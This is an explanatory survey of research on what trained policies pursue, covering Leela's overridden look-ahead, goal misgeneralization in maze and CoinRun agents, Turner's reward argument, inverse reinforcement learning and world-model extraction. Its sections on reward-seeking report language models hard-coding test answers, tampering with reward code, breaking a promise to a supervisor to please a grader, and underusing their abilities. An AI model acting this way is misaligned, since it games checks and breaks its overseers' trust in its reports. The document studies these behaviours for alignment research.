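Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found had failed there. Changing the activations at the third move's destination square again had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. A probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

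They also cut the attention connection from the third move's square to the first's. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same head at once. In one puzzle with a checkmate on the second move, the cut reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead still supported the correct move, but not strongly enough for Leela to choose it.

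When the network overrides the correct move, it often does so very late in its computation. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step. Only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, displaced it.

Training did not directly teach Leela to reject these moves. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the forgotten puzzles to the search program that Leela learns to imitate, the program favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. They think such positions rarely or never came up in training, and that Leela applies a preference that works well in ordinary games but not in these positions.

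### Steering against safe play

To find out what this preference might be, Sandmann and colleagues measured which properties of a position each layer favours. They took the properties, such as king safety and threats, from the hand-written formulas in Stockfish, a conventional chess program. For each layer, they averaged the change in a property over all legal moves, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. For example, if a layer gives 60% to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 20, the average change is −2. The early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

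They then used positions from ordinary games to calculate a direction in the network's activations that would reduce Leela's emphasis on avoiding the opponent's threats. Adding this direction at the second-to-last layer made Leela choose the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let Leela solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. It also let Leela solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to recover, so the change must do more than undo an override. It makes Leela more aggressive, and most of these puzzles reward aggressive play. The result supports the idea that a preference for safety causes many of the failures, but the 71.7% doesn't measure how many.

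The study shows that a network can contain a working mechanism without acting on its result. It doesn't explain how the late layers represent safety or how they weigh it against the look-ahead. Stockfish's formulas may also divide up the game differently than Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but they ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one.

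### Predicting actions on new inputs

A saliency map predicts little beyond the effect of changing part of one image, as the shifted Breakout wall showed. A Shapley value also applies to only one state. In the first braking example, speed and distance each get a value of 0.375 at v = 3 and d = 4. An engineer could not infer from those values that at v = 1 the car coasts at every distance.

A surrogate policy produces an output for every input, but ReShap's surrogates learn only from states that the network visits, so their outputs for unusual states may be unreliable.

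The CoinRun explanation did better, because it correctly predicted how the edited networks would fail on a large set of random levels. Its success may depend on how varied the training was. Two of the researchers judged about 20% of the features interpretable on average in networks trained on only 100 levels, compared with about 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on. If the pattern is real, attribution will be least helpful for networks with narrow training, which are also the most likely to fail in new situations. The networks trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels.

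Knowing a mechanism can help predict what a network will do in untested positions, but only if the mechanism determines the output. Someone who used Leela's look-ahead to predict that it would play the winning move in every puzzle, solved or forgotten, would be wrong about 27% of the time. Knowing that Leela prefers safe play helps, since 57% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. But Leela plays many winning sacrifices, and nobody can reliably tell from the position alone which ones it will reject without knowing how the late layers weigh safety against look-ahead.

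## Does a trained policy pursue the reward it was trained on?

Training can give a policy tendencies that nobody intended, such as Leela's preference for safe play. Whether a policy trained with rewards ends up trying to get reward depends on how rewards affect the network.

### What one reward changes

Engineers train many policies with policy-gradient methods. The network picks an action at random according to its current probabilities, and the training program then updates the weights θ:

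θ ← θ + α · A · ∇log π(a | h)

The gradient, ∇log π(a | h), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log probability of the chosen action fastest. A is the advantage, here the return minus the policy's usual return from that point, and α sets the step size.

Suppose a network's only weights are its scores for "left" and "right", which a softmax turns into probabilities. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The network goes left, the advantage is +1 and the step size is 1. The gradient of the log-probability of going left is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right score. The new scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of going left rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Going left again with the same advantage and step size would raise it to about 0.82. If the first advantage had been −1, the probability would have fallen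 to about 0.27.

Averaged over the policy's own choices, these updates point in the direction that raises expected return fastest, which is why the method works. But the reward doesn't enter the network. An advantage of 2 with a step size of 0.5 would have produced the same two scores, so nobody could work out the reward from them. Deleting the code that computes the reward after training doesn't change how the policy acts.

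Some networks, including the CoinRun one, also estimate future reward. Training programs use these estimates to calculate the advantage, but the policy does not have to use them to choose an action.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that policies trained on a reward will generally not have that reward as their main aim. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. This definition concerns the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer need not contain a search, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer.

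In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in, such as those for recognising trash and moving the arm. Later the robot learns that the button changes its own network. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. If the robot plans ahead to get trash into cans, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button and neglect the trash.

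In response to the objection that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training levels, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals whose overriding aim is to do so.

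Some learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return. Turner points out that these proofs assume the agent explores more thoroughly than any real agent could. This assumption can fail badly when a softmax turns action scores into probabilities. An action whose score is 20 below that of the only alternative has a probability of about two in a billion, so the agent may never try it during training and observe its reward.

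Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He also wrote that he had not analysed what happens when a network starts out as a pretrained language model.

### Cheese and corners

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what a policy does when something that always accompanied the reward no longer does. They trained a network to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network ignored it and went to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Similarly, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a network on CoinRun levels with the coin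 at the far right, where it normally is. The network typically ran past a coin in the middle and on to the end.

The policy-gradient formula explains how this can happen. Suppose the left score minus the right score is b + cx, where x is 1 if the cheese is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The weight b is a tendency to go left wherever the cheese is, and c is a tendency to go towards the cheese. If the cheese is always on the left in training, x is always 1, so both weights receive the same updates. Starting from 0, the step in the first example raises each weight to 0.5, and the probability of going left becomes 0.73. If the cheese is then placed on the right, b − c is 0 and the probability of going left is 0.5.

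The starting weights can affect how the network behaves outside training. If b starts at 0.2 and c at −0.2, the same step leaves them at 0.7 and 0.3. The network still goes left with a probability of 0.73 when the cheese is on the left, so nothing looks different in training, but it now goes left 60% of the time when the cheese is on the right. With the starting values swapped, that falls to 40%. Real networks show the same sensitivity. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified maze, reports that an agent's preference for a goal's colour or its shape could change when the researchers retrained it with only the random seed changed.

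More varied training can separate the tendencies. Suppose both weights are at 0.5 and the next level has the cheese on the right. The network goes left and gets an advantage of −1. The update lowers b to 0 and raises c to 1, so the network now favours whichever side has the cheese. Shah and colleagues got a comparable result in CoinRun when they placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. The network learned to collect coins anywhere.

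Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the maze networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained this 3.5-million-weight network with the cheese placed at random in the top-right 5-by-5 region. Mini and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting that it will. A formula based on three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

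One of those distances, the straight line from the split to the cheese, helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. A policy that took the quickest route to a reward would choose based only on walking distance. This network seems to respond to cheese that is close by in the picture, even if a wall makes the route long.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network had high values at the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. This changed the network's most probable action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

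They then set a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5. That stage of the network has 32,768 activations. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near its usual path to the corner. In small mazes with no cheese, the probability of each step along the direct route to the chosen spot averaged 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised this to 0.695. Even at 0.695 per step, the network has only a 2.6% chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong move. Putting real cheese at the spot worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

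Mini and colleagues could also weaken one of the network's tendencies and strengthen another. They recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, and subtracted that difference while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to head there, and both edits worked when applied together. But adding the cheese difference did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

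A follow-up analysis, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, describes components that push towards the cheese or the corner depending on the maze, with the larger total deciding the action. The weights b and c combine in much the same way. Listing the network's tendencies and the conditions that strengthen each therefore summarizes it better than saying "it wants cheese" or "it wants the corner".

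A maze-solving network received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese in training, but the trained network regularly goes past the cheese. This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces policies that pursue reward. But the network's only input is a picture of the maze, with no information about how its training worked, so it couldn't have pursued reward for its own sake.

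### Policies that know about their grader

A reply on Turner's post argues that when policies do have such information, gradient descent should tend over time to find ones that pick the actions they predict will be rewarded. Reward signals are imperfect, so the action that earns the most reward is sometimes not the one that best completes the task. A policy that understands its situation and picks actions for their predicted reward will then earn more than one that just tries to do the task, and gradient descent favours policies that earn more.

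Turner answered with the example of an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A blueberry worth 100 is at the end of a maze. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it can avoid that update by staying out of the maze. Another commenter objected that an agent able to foresee this could also foresee the reward of 100 and would go and get it. That is true of an agent that chooses actions by predicting their reward, as many systems with built-in planners do. But a policy-gradient agent might predict the reward and still choose on some other basis, so the objection assumes that the agent pursues reward, which is the point in dispute.

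Language models have since become known for reward hacking, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to tests instead of solving the problem. Some people took this as evidence against Turner, who replied that "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model that hard-codes test answers has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification, which his argument never ruled out. A reward optimizer would try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that computes it. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering with its own reward function, which the model did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

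But Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that an agent would develop other aims before it had any concept of reward. Language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that both tries to influence the reward signal and chooses reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

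The most direct test so far is by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the program that scores its answers, and checked whether its behaviour followed. To do this, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

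gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when users prefer it)

If a model learned only that the grader favors a style, it might adopt that style because it assumed users liked it too. Making the grader's preferences conflict with those of users, or of the company's leadership, rules out that explanation.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. In pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

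They also tested honesty. In some documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in others the two are swapped. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The late model broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early model, the figures were 40% and 24%.

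The method gave mostly sensible results on models with known leanings. For a model trained to exploit its tests, the average gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. One exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations, possibly because the original model already leaned that way.

These results support the reply to Turner, since the o3 models' choices came to depend more on beliefs about the grader as training continued, but they don't show that the models are reward optimizers by Turner's definition. Breaking the promise also completes the task, so the model never had to choose between completing the task and earning reward. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even ones, and the model answered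 4. But the researchers say they picked their transcripts by hand, and Turner's definition requires a reliable pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* draws finer distinctions among possible agents, separating one that seeks reward over a whole run, one that seeks only the return that follows its current action, and one that seeks whatever gets it selected for use, even if that means less reward. In a forum discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers doubts that invented documents will keep working on more capable models, which may notice that the documents' claims are false.

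### Newcomb's problem

The policy-gradient formula assumes that the environment reacts only to the policy's actions, not to the policy itself. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, violates this assumption. A player can take both a transparent box and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a highly accurate predictor has forecast that the player will take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

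Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. That means taking one box, because people who do so usually find it full. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. That means taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both always adds $1,000.

Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that the learning signal determines which decision theory a trained agent's choices will match. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns only from the payoffs it receives will learn to take one box, because that choice is correlated with larger payoffs. If the agent also compares each payoff with what the other choice would have paid, it will learn to take both boxes.

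We can test this with the formalisation in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), where the contents of the box fail to match the player's action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.01, taking one box pays $990,000 on average and taking two pays $11,000. A policy-gradient learner that sees only these payoffs will learn to take one box, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A learner that compares the two choices with the box's contents held fixed finds in every round that taking both pays $1,000 more, so it learns to take both. Casper is right in this case.

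However, a trained policy samples its actions at random, and a predictor might know the policy's probabilities but not the action it will sample. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the policy is more likely to take one box than two. A policy that takes one box 99% of the time always finds the box full. It gets $1,000,000 in most rounds and $1,001,000 in the rare rounds when it takes both, so the updates make taking both more likely. Once the policy is more likely to take both, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Taking both then pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so the updates continue to favor taking both. The learner ends up taking two boxes even though it used only the payoffs it received, contrary to Casper's argument. Training has also reduced its reward from about $1,000,000 a round to about $1,000.

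Some learners keep a running estimate of each option's payoff and usually take the option with the higher estimate. With this predictor, such a learner doesn't settle on either choice. While it favours one box, its occasional trials of two boxes push the two-box estimate towards $1,001,000. When that estimate passes the one-box estimate, the learner switches, finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000. If each new payoff counts for 10% of the estimate, this lowers the two-box estimate by about $100,000. The learner goes back to one box and needs about 44 more trials of two boxes before it switches again. Casper cites a proof that learners of this type can fail to converge, or converge on a policy that isn't the best, in several problems like Newcomb's.

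In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), ordinary learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem, as Casper would predict. The learners included SARSA, which maintains running estimates.

Casper also considers a version in which both boxes are transparent. Standard methods credit an action only with the rewards that come after it, so a learner that sees a full box learns to take both. He suggests crediting each action with the reward from the whole run, including earlier rewards, so that training improves the policy as a whole. But in this problem all the money arrives after the choice, so there is no earlier reward to add.

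Even if there were, it would usually cancel out. In the first example, going left changes the two scores by 0.5 and −0.5 for each unit of reward, while going right changes them by −0.5 and 0.5. Each happens half the time, so a reward the network had already received would have no effect on average if it was unrelated to the draw. For an earlier payment to teach the policy to take one box, the predictor would need to have based it on a forecast of the draw itself.

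## Can goals and beliefs be recovered from a policy?

Because the training reward is an unreliable guide to a network's goal, researchers also try to infer goals from the policy itself. This is hard because an agent's actions depend on its world model as well as its goal. A world model here means an estimate of how likely each next state is after each action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe three problems, each of which starts from two of these things and looks for the third:

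- Planning starts from a world model and a goal, and derives a policy.
- Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model, and infers a goal, usually in the form of a reward function.
- Their own method starts from a policy and its goals, and infers a world model.

If the goal and the world model are both unknown, many pairs of them can fit the same action. A car that drives into a cardboard box may have the goal of hitting it, or a world model that predicts the box will blow away.

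### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even if we know the world model, behaviour doesn't determine the goal. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with anything an agent could do.

The classical formulation of inverse reinforcement learning doesn't exclude this answer. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give it as a search for the reward r that achieves

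max over r of min over π of [J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)]

Here J is the expected return, π_E is the policy of the observed agent (the "expert"), and π is any policy. The search is for a reward that maximizes the difference between the expert's return and the highest return any policy can get. This difference can never exceed zero, because the expert's own policy is among the candidates for π, and a reward of zero everywhere makes it exactly zero.

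Many other rewards also fit. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. We can also add γF(s′) − F(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where F is any bounded function of the state. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −F of the starting state. This is the same for every policy, so the same policies remain optimal. For example, if F measures closeness to the cheese, the new reward includes a bonus for each step towards it, even if the original reward was only for reaching it.

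We also have to assume that the agent is competent. A policy that gets the highest possible return under a reward r gets the lowest possible return under −r. A perfect chess player could therefore be trying to win and doing it perfectly, or trying to lose and doing it as badly as possible.

If we assume that the agent is optimal, experiments can narrow down what its rewards might be. Suppose a robot can collect only one of two objects. Object A is one step away, object B is three steps away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot chooses B, then B's reward times 0.81 must be at least A's reward, so B is worth at least 1.23 times as much as A. If we move B to five steps away and the robot now chooses A, B is worth at most 1.52 times as much. Further experiments would narrow the range but could never reveal the scale of the rewards. The answer also depends on γ. If γ is really 0.5,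 the same two choices imply that B is worth between 4 and 16 times as much as A.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, summarise what such experiments need to identify a goal. The agent must see the full state, always maximise its utility and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

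Maximum-entropy methods allow for mistakes by assuming that an agent takes better routes more often, in the simplest case according to a softmax of their returns. If an agent takes one of two routes 73% of the time, then under this softmax the returns must differ by 1. Doubling the rewards would raise 73% to 88%, so the scale of the rewards can be inferred from behavior, but only because the method assumes how noisy the agent's choices are. An agent with rewards twice as large and choices twice as noisy would behave identically.

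### Rewards written as code

Many modern methods represent the inferred reward as a neural network, which is as hard to read as the policy it is meant to explain. GRACE (Sapora et al.) instead represents the reward as a Python program.

GRACE starts with recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random. A language model reads some of the expert's recordings and writes several programs that assign a number to each state. GRACE scores each program on how well it gives high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to the random agent's. The language model then revises the better programs using examples of states they scored wrongly, and GRACE keeps the best of the old and new versions. It can also train a new policy on the best program and add that policy's states to the examples that should score low.

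The main tests used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball. On all 20 levels, eight expert runs per task were enough for GRACE to find a program that scored the expert's states above the others. Sapora and colleagues then trained new policies on the inferred rewards. The table compares their success rates with those of policies trained on the true reward and policies trained with GAIL, an older method that trains a network to tell expert behaviour from other behaviour.

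| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 21% | 26% | 0% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks at once | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GAIL had 2,000 expert runs per task, but the two methods differed in their inputs as well as their number of examples. GRACE's programs read a list of what each square contains, while GAIL's network worked from images. GRACE did much worse than the true reward on the matching-door task, which the researchers invented so that the language model could not have seen it in training. It also fell behind GAIL on a simulated humanoid robot, with a return of at most 5,921 against 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's state.

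GRACE narrows the set of rewards partly through the language model, which is more likely to write programs that resemble sensible tasks. This helps recover the task, but it doesn't show what the expert was computing. The BabyAI expert was a program that solves the levels algorithmically, so it contained no learned reward.

One GRACE result shows that an expert's goal can remain ambiguous. The first reward for the two-door task was correct, but policies trained on it sometimes got stuck. Sapora and colleagues asked the language model for a reward that rises steadily during an expert run, and policies trained on the new version learned the task much faster. Both reward programs separated the expert's states from the others, so the expert's behaviour gives no reason to think the second describes the expert's goal more accurately.

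### Extracting a world model

Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable policy contains enough information to reconstruct its environment. Their theorem covers policies that receive a goal as part of their input. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other.

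The simplest goals in the theorem are to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. An observer can combine these into a sequence, whose depth is the number of subgoals, and can also set a goal that is met by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

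The policy can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. This requirement is called a regret bound. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this policy must succeed at least 72% of the time.

To extract a probability, the observer gives the policy a choice of two bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with a probability of 0.3, and the observer doesn't know this number. The robot's goal is to do either of the following:

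- turn left first, and then have the door open at most k times in ten presses
- turn right first, and then have the door open more than k times in ten presses

The robot can't change how often the door opens, so only its choice of turn matters. For k = 2, the door has a 38% chance of opening at most k times, so the best policy turns right. For k = 3, the chance is 65%, so it turns left. From the switch at k = 3, the observer can infer that the probability of a press opening the door is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a hundred presses, the switch comes at k = 30 and the range narrows to 0.296 to 0.306.

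A less reliable policy may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, the robot can accept a bet that is half as likely to succeed as the other, so with ten presses it may switch anywhere from 2 to 4. In general, if p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each press adds two subgoals, so a goal with 1,000 presses has a depth of 2,001. For the door, with δ at 0.1, the bound is then about 0.015. Even a policy that succeeds a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) has a bound of about 0.046. An agent with even modest success at very long goals must therefore have accurate information about common transitions, though it may have none about rare ones. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound at δ = 0.1 is also about 0.001, so the policy could treat the event as impossible.

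Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

For agents that pursue only one-step goals, however, Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. A robot that must open a door at the next step by pressing one of two buttons needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

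The theorem also doesn't apply to the braking network or to Leela, because neither takes a goal as input, so an observer can't offer them bets. The goals in the proof are also unusual. Few designers would train a robot to have a door open at most three times in ten, and a robot could be good at ordinary errands without being good at this. However, the proof needs only a small set of such goals, not every goal of a given depth.

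### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the policy never acts at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For policies that act at random, δ must be below 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn always does at least half as well as the best policy on these bets, so an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the observer looks for the point where the robot becomes more likely to turn left than right. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, with the error bound for the door rising from about 0.015 to 0.020 for 1,000 presses and δ at 0.1.

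The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that can't see anything can wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough. It only has to choose the right bet at the start, which requires knowing the door's probability. Cifuentes points out that such a robot can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a robot that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

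Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work. The original bets combine many sequences, since three openings in ten presses can occur in 120 orders. The new goals combine only two, such as "the door opens once" and "the door stays closed s times in a row". If the door opens with probability 0.3, it is more likely to stay closed three times in a row (34%) than to open once, but less likely to stay closed four times in a row (24%). So if the choice switches from the second sequence to the first between s = 3 and s = 4, the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

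### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An observer could extract the door's probability from a table that lists the best first turn for every bet as easily as from a planner, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction.

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to learn how it uses such information, as they did with the Sokoban network's representation of how boxes move.

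Whether the extracted model counts as the agent's beliefs depends on what we assume about the agent. Suppose the robot switches at 6 in ten presses. If we assume that the robot is good at achieving its goals, we learn that the door opens about 60% of the time. If we assume only that it chooses well according to its own world model, we learn that the model predicts about 60%, and the true rate could still be 30%. Richens and colleagues show that the same extraction method and error bound work under either assumption. An observer can then find out whether the robot is mistaken by separately measuring how often the door opens.

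Both readings assume that the robot pursues the goal it was given. A robot that always turns left, whatever its goal, would seem to believe that the door never opens. The observer could detect this by swapping which direction stands for which bet, but subtler preferences would be harder to find.

### Measuring goal-directedness

How strongly an agent pursues a goal is a separate question from which goal it has. An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these cases with the following measure:

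goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return its abilities allow − random return)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It achieves 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures badly and could average only 16 cm scores 1 if it does so, even though its towers are shorter.

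Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model's abilities allow by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a careful model measures each block several times. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors of the same size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the environment randomly changed the model's actions or inserted distracting text.

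They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't make full use of its abilities.

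The measure depends on the model making a full effort in the separate tests. If the model in the tower example had been careless there too, the simulation might have put its best height at 16.5 cm instead of 17, and its score would have risen from 0.75 to 1. The measure also depends on the model knowing how to combine the parts. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, though in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, such as a trained preference for short answers.

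### Checking actions against beliefs

An agent can also fail because its beliefs about its surroundings are wrong. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It received the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move.

The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having. An observer who saw only these runs might infer a second, weaker goal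 of collecting keys.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict each square's contents from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe was right for about 75% of squares, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. After the reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 60%, while a different probe became better at predicting the next move.

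These decoded maps let them judge a move by what the model seemed to represent. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, account for many of the mistakes. This seems plausible, but a wrong move will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Across all moves, the model's choices matched the decoded map less well than the real grid. In 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of moves were right on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded one. The match with the decoded map improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and goal.

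The maps also may not guide the model's choice of move. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions where they had trained the probe, the choice didn't change. Replacing activations had an effect only when they did it in all layers at once and at other positions in the text. As with some of the Sokoban probes, information that a probe can decode may have little influence on what the network does.

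### Is there an objective answer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a model of an agent fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They mainly criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises a given utility function.

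One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse in a maze without any cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching perfectly. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases are weak objections to the measure of Everitt and colleagues. If nothing the mouse does affects the return, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the score is undefined. That is the right result, because such a maze provides no evidence about the mouse's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that accounting for an agent's abilities could deal with such examples.

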